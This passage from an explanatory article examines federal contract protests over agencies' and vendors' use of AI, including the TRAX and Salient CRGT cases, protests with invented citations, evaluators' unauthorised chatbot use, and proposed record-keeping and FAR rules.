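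To start a challenge, GAO also requires a vendor to make "credible allegations that are supported by evidence". This is difficult for a vendor that suspects an evaluator used a chatbot but has seen only a short explanation of why it lost. A rule the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 might help. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that a vendor that asked for an independent review within the agency would receive a redacted copy of the source selection decision and could then add to its arguments. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Wiley, describes agencies as "authorized" to provide the document, but the text Greenberg Traurig quotes says they must ensure the vendor gets it. The Defense Department must already provide this document when it debriefs losing vendors on awards above $150 million.

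### What a vendor can challenge at the RFI stage

A vendor usually can't protest how an agency handled its response to an RFI, because there is no award to contest. But it can challenge a later decision based on poor market research, such as an RFP that only one product could satisfy or a contract awarded without competition.

Even then, the firm has to show that it could have done the work. Hydraulics International challenged the Army's plan to buy aviation maintenance units from a single company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hydraulics’ Protest Tossed for Inability to Produce Power Unit* (2025), Judge David Tapp called the Army's conduct "deeply troubling" and criticised it for failing to do meaningful market research, but dismissed the case because Hydraulics couldn't produce a compliant unit in time.

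A vendor can also sue too early. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Gets Court to Throw Out Strata-G’s Aircraft Support Protest* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed Strata-G's suit over a Department of Homeland Security competition with an advisory first phase. The judge found that the company had not yet suffered a concrete injury, but said it could return with a "ripe" case. An agency that uses an advisory phase to discourage weak vendors may therefore face the lawsuit later, months into the full competition.

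Work assigned under an existing contract can be even harder to challenge. The law firm Pillsbury describes a September 2025 case in which the State Department assigned helicopter maintenance to a company under an order the company already held. A competitor argued that the department should have opened the work to competition or reserved it for small firms, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction.

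### The TRAX case

In May 2025 the Army invited proposals for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range, a Defense Department test range in New Mexico, and received three. One came from Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, and another from TRAX International, which did similar work at an Army test site in Yuma. According to GAO's later account, the evaluators' findings favoured Southwest Range on quality and TRAX on price.

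| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Findings on management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good | Outstanding |
| Findings on continuity | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
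| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated cost | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The Army's source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's technical advantages justified paying $29.4 million, or about 7%, more than TRAX's price. TRAX protested to GAO on several grounds, one of which concerned the single weakness in the table. The evaluators had criticised TRAX for planning to realign the existing staff by mirroring the range's own organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the relevant section described such a plan.

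The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error but argued that the mistake was harmless. GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The official who chose Southwest Range had listed the weakness, but he relied on Southwest Range's strengths, not the weakness, to explain why that proposal was better. Continuity of operations was also significantly less important than management and staffing under the RFP. GAO's decision does not mention AI.

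In late July TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, asking for a new evaluation and award decision. In its complaint, quoted in Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, TRAX called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. TRAX argued that, given the price difference, removing the weakness could have changed the result.

The Army has denied only part of this. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, the Army said the source selection authority did not use AI. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did, and never explained how the mistake happened. This matters because TRAX alleges that the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit to reporters. No ruling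 appears to be public as of early December 2026, so whether the board used AI remains unresolved.

The false weakness alone is poor evidence of AI use. The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, and either a tired evaluator or a language model could have attached it to the wrong section.

TRAX has a better argument about price. Without the weakness, its continuity rating might have risen to "outstanding", and the two companies would then have had the same rating on every factor, with TRAX $29.4 million cheaper. But the source selection authority compared the findings behind the ratings as well as the ratings. Even without the weakness, Southwest Range would have had nine strengths, five of them significant, while TRAX would have had five, one of them significant.

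TRAX also questions whether a person or an AI tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. If a tool did, GAO's reasoning would be weaker, because GAO relied on those strengths to call the error harmless. However, GAO had checked several of them against the proposals, and a finding that matches the proposal is hard to challenge whether a person or a tool drafted it. For example, TRAX claimed that Southwest Range had promised to keep only 97% of existing staff, although the evaluators had praised it for promising 100%. GAO found that the 97% figure referred to the start of the previous contract in 2019, and that the evaluators had read the proposal correctly.

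TRAX had benefited from the same rule a few months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports that GAO let the Army choose TRAX over Southwest Range for work at three other test centres, although TRAX's offer was $55 million higher. GAO again accepted that a better management proposal could justify a higher price.

David Smalley of Seekr, a company that sells AI for defence, argues in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (2026) that a win for TRAX could call into question other awards in which agencies used AI. That seems unlikely to happen automatically, because each protester would still have to find an error in its own evaluation and show that the error mattered.

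### Salient CRGT

The other accusation came from Salient CRGT, which wanted to run cloud services for the government's background-check system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received 11 quotations and chose Omni Fed in June 2025. Salient protested, and the agency agreed to reevaluate both companies' quotations. It chose Omni a second time, at $472 million compared with Salient's $550 million. Salient received the lowest possible rating for two of the three main quality factors, both of which the agency judged from oral presentations.

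In its second protest, Salient claimed that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. GAO addressed this claim in a footnote to its 5 January decision, *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026). The agency had attested that "human evaluators" assessed the quotations, and Salient did not respond in its later comments. GAO therefore treated the AI claim as abandoned and dismissed it. GAO considered the rest of the protest and denied it.

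GAO therefore did not rule on whether an agency may let AI evaluate quotations. The agency's answer also does not rule out that human evaluators used an AI tool. Burr & Forman suggests that vendors ask in debriefings how much an agency used generative AI. Asking might have given Salient something to respond with.

Even with better evidence, Salient would have had trouble showing prejudice. GAO reasoned that Salient would still have been far more expensive than Omni if it had received top ratings throughout, and the agency had already passed over another vendor with equally high ratings and a higher price. Salient would probably have had to show that AI had distorted Omni's evaluation as well as its own.

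### Rejecting a vendor for suspected AI writing

GAO and the courts do not seem to have published a decision on an agency that rejected a proposal on suspicion that AI wrote it, but the outcome of a challenge is fairly predictable from the ordinary tests.

Suppose a detector flags the drafting firm's AI-written proposal, and the contracting officer rejects it as "AI-generated" although the RFP has no rule on AI. If the firm was otherwise a serious contender, it would probably win a protest because AI use was not a stated evaluation factor.

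An evaluator might instead write, "The RFP asks how the product handles records with missing inspection dates. Pages 12 to 15 describe record import but do not address missing dates." This criticism falls under a stated factor and is valid whether a person or a chatbot wrote those pages. The table shows the same distinction for other reasons for rejection.

| Reason for rejection | What in the RFP could support it | What the file should contain |
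|---|---|---|
| The text sounds like AI | Nothing, unless the RFP restricts AI | No evidence would be enough without a rule |
| The proposal lacks substance | The technical factors | The question asked and the pages that fail to answer it |
| A customer does not exist | The experience or past performance factor | A record of the search, the call and the vendor's reply |
| The vendor broke a ban on AI | An eligibility clause | An admission, drafts, or a chatbot's instructions left in the text |
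| The vendor omitted a required certification | The clause that requires it | The incomplete form |

The last column omits detector scores because a score is better used as a reason to ask questions. A careful agency would tell the vendor why it suspects AI, ask how the vendor wrote the proposal, and record the answer. If the agency runs a detector on one proposal, it should run the same version with the same cutoff on all of them. GAO requires agencies to treat vendors evenhandedly, and if only some proposals are tested, a losing firm could point to a nearly identical winning proposal that was not.

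If the RFP bans AI and a firm that lied about using it wins, a competitor may also argue that the firm was never eligible. The competitor will need evidence too, and a detector score is unlikely to persuade GAO when the agency can point to the firm's signed certification. Another practical drawback of a ban is that the agency may have to defend the honesty of a vendor it knows little about.

### Protests with invented citations

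Chatbots have also made protests easier to write. Burr & Forman found no public decisions on AI misuse in federal contract disputes before 2025, but counted 31 filings in 2025, which led to 20 decisions.

| 2025 | Filings | Decisions | Warnings | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 23 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Court of Federal Claims | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
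| Civilian Board of Contract Appeals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 31 filings were less than 1% of the about 3,600 disputes that these tribunals and a small-business appeals office handle each year. The count is an undercount, because most GAO protests end without a published decision and Burr & Forman could not count protests that a chatbot drafted without obvious mistakes. The firm expected more misuse in 2026, but no comparable count for this year seems to exist yet.

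Nineteen of the 20 decisions involved companies that represented themselves. A company without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and filing costs it little. It may also trust chatbot output that describes its case as strong. Only three litigants admitted using a language model, while eight denied it, including one that blamed its false citations on limited access to legal databases.

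GAO looks for decisions that don't exist, real decisions with invented conclusions, and citations that don't support the argument. The last is weaker evidence of AI, since lawyers also stretch precedents without it. In one case, a judge at the Court of Federal Claims noticed another possible sign of AI, replies that arrived within hours of the government's briefs. The tribunals object to the false citations rather than to the use of AI. The court wrote in another case that "use of AI, by itself, does not violate this Court's Rules".

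GAO's only sanction in 2025 was against Oready, which had filed 15 protests in eight months without a lawyer. GAO dismissed four of them in a single decision that September, but Oready filed more after the sanction. The Armed Services Board sanctioned a law firm by striking a brief in which more than 70% of the citations were inaccurate. The firm said it had safeguards, but the board called them "woefully insufficient".

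Nobody seems to have published the total cost of these filings. Government lawyers spent significant time identifying the false citations in the law firm's brief, and the board then did its own search and found more. Suppose a brief contains 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to check. The government's lawyer and the tribunal would each spend about five hours on it. A paused contract may well cost more, because an agency could wait up to 100 days for GAO to reject a protest that took an afternoon to write.

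Burr & Forman proposes that tribunals require litigants to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have verified the facts and citations. The certification seems more useful than the disclosure because it also covers mistakes made by people, and a tribunal can check it by looking up the cited cases.

### Evaluators who use AI without permission

An agency may not know that its own evaluators used AI. An official with 40 proposals to read and little time might paste one into a public chatbot and ask for the proposal's weaknesses. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) calls this "shadow AI" and warns that it can introduce criteria that were never in the solicitation or false statements about a proposal.

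The article advises losing vendors to look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, sudden changes of style, and statements that a proposal "lacks sufficient detail". Most of these are as unreliable as the signs that officials look for in vendors' writing. Evaluators made that criticism long before chatbots, often accurately. A false description of the proposal is much more useful to a protester, because it may be a ground for protest whether a person or AI wrote it.

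Unauthorised use can also lead to illegal disclosure, which approved use may avoid. Federal law forbids officials from knowingly disclosing vendors' proposal information before an award, except as the law allows. An evaluator who uploads a confidential price table to a public chatbot may have broken that law even if the resulting summary is correct.

A ban alone will probably not stop evaluators from using public chatbots, for the same reason that bans on vendors' use of AI are hard to enforce. An agency can make public chatbots less tempting by giving evaluators an approved tool and enough time. It can also ask each evaluator, before the award, to list any AI tools used. If an evaluator admits to using a public chatbot, the contracting officer can have the agency's lawyers look into the disclosure and ask a different evaluator to check the affected findings against the proposal. That might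 take a day or two, while discovering the problem during a protest could mean repeating the evaluation.

### What evaluators should keep on file

Agencies already lose protests because they can't explain their findings. In a January 2026 case, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the evaluation contained too little explanation for a judge to review (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*). *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026), apparently about the same case, reports that the protester had a "substantial chance" of winning under a proper evaluation.

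GAO upheld two protests against the Defense Intelligence Agency later that month in *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026). SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* explains that the contract was to go to the highest-rated technical proposal with a fair price. An unsupported technical finding is more likely to affect the outcome under that rule than in the TRAX case, where the source selection authority weighed several factors and explained which ones decided the award.

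For each finding that AI helped to produce, an evaluator should keep:

- the name and version of the tool, and the date, since suppliers often update their models
- the prompt and a list of the documents the tool received
- the tool's original output
- the page of the proposal that supports the finding
- the name of the person who checked that page, and any correction
- the reason the finding matters under a stated factor

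Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tool used by the Army's evaluation board produced the false weakness about TRAX. An evaluator filling in this record would have had to find the page where TRAX proposed to realign staff by mirroring the range's structure. The only mention of mirroring was in a different section, so the evaluator would probably have deleted the weakness within minutes. The page number is the main safeguard in this example. Knowing the model's version would not have prevented the mistake.

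The other items would have helped later. With the prompt and output on file, the Army could have shown whether the tool invented the weakness or a person misread an accurate summary. If the board had used no AI, a signed statement saying so would have left TRAX with little basis for its claim. The record would not have changed GAO's ruling that the error was harmless, but it might have removed a reason to go to court.

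The source selection authority could also have checked the findings that decided the award. The contract was worth about $450 million, and looking up the pages behind Southwest Range's five significant strengths would have taken perhaps half an hour.

Page checks take longer in a larger competition, but the time is still reasonable. If the hypothetical agency has 30 full proposals with ten findings each, and each check takes three minutes, the evaluators need 15 hours in total, on top of the 360 hours they will already spend evaluating the proposals.

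Agencies have some reason to keep fewer records. A saved output that contains six errors gives a losing vendor's lawyer six things to ask about, even if evaluators corrected them all. GAO has also generally let agencies discard individual evaluators' notes when the final report adequately supports the ratings. Special Operations Command's plan not to save its tool's reports may therefore survive a protest if its evaluators write good reports of their own. But if one of those reports contained an unexplained mistake, the command would be in the Army's position, unable to show where the mistake came from. Saved output would also be the best available evidence that people had checked the tool's work, because it would show the errors they corrected.

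The protester still has the burden of showing that an agency's decision was unreasonable, so Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, overstated current law when he told Federal News Network that agencies now "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. Rushing hopes that TRAX can use discovery to find out how the Army used AI. TRAX may get less than he expects, because the court normally decides protests on the agency's own record and allows additions only when it can't review the decision properly without them. The court would have a better reason to allow additions if the agency had deleted its prompts and outputs.

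### Calls for a government-wide rule

The FAR specifies who may make an award decision but not how far that person, or the evaluators, may rely on AI. The experts who appealed to the FAR Council in October 2026 want standards to fill that gap, according to Federal News Network. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, had described one possible standard in August while discussing the TRAX case. He wanted agencies to state in solicitations whether they will use AI and for what, and to explain how people validate the results.

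The strongest reason for a common rule is that vendors can't easily challenge something they don't know about. Timm, speaking to Washington Technology, predicted more protests but warned that vendors will struggle to prove their claims if agencies don't report their use of AI. Vendors bidding to Special Operations Command currently know that a tool may summarise their proposals, but those bidding elsewhere may not know whether this happens. A common rule would also specify what evaluators should save, which would be more useful than leaving each office to decide after a protest arrives.

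The argument against a detailed rule is that the existing tests already cover most of the harm. Citing a weakness the proposal doesn't have is unreasonable, and applying an unstated criterion is improper, whether the error came from a chatbot or a person. A detailed rule would also give losing vendors more procedural mistakes to protest, such as failing to save a prompt. And it would go against the purpose of the current FAR overhaul, because the executive order behind the overhaul calls for a rulebook that contains only what statutes require or what is essential to sound purchasing.

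A short rule could meet most of these objections. It might require agencies to say in the solicitation which evaluation tasks AI may perform, and to keep the tool's output and the page reference for every finding that reaches the source selection authority. It would not need to name particular tools, since any list would soon be out of date, or require separate approval for each use. Protesters would still have to show that a mistake affected the result, so a missing prompt alone should not overturn an award.
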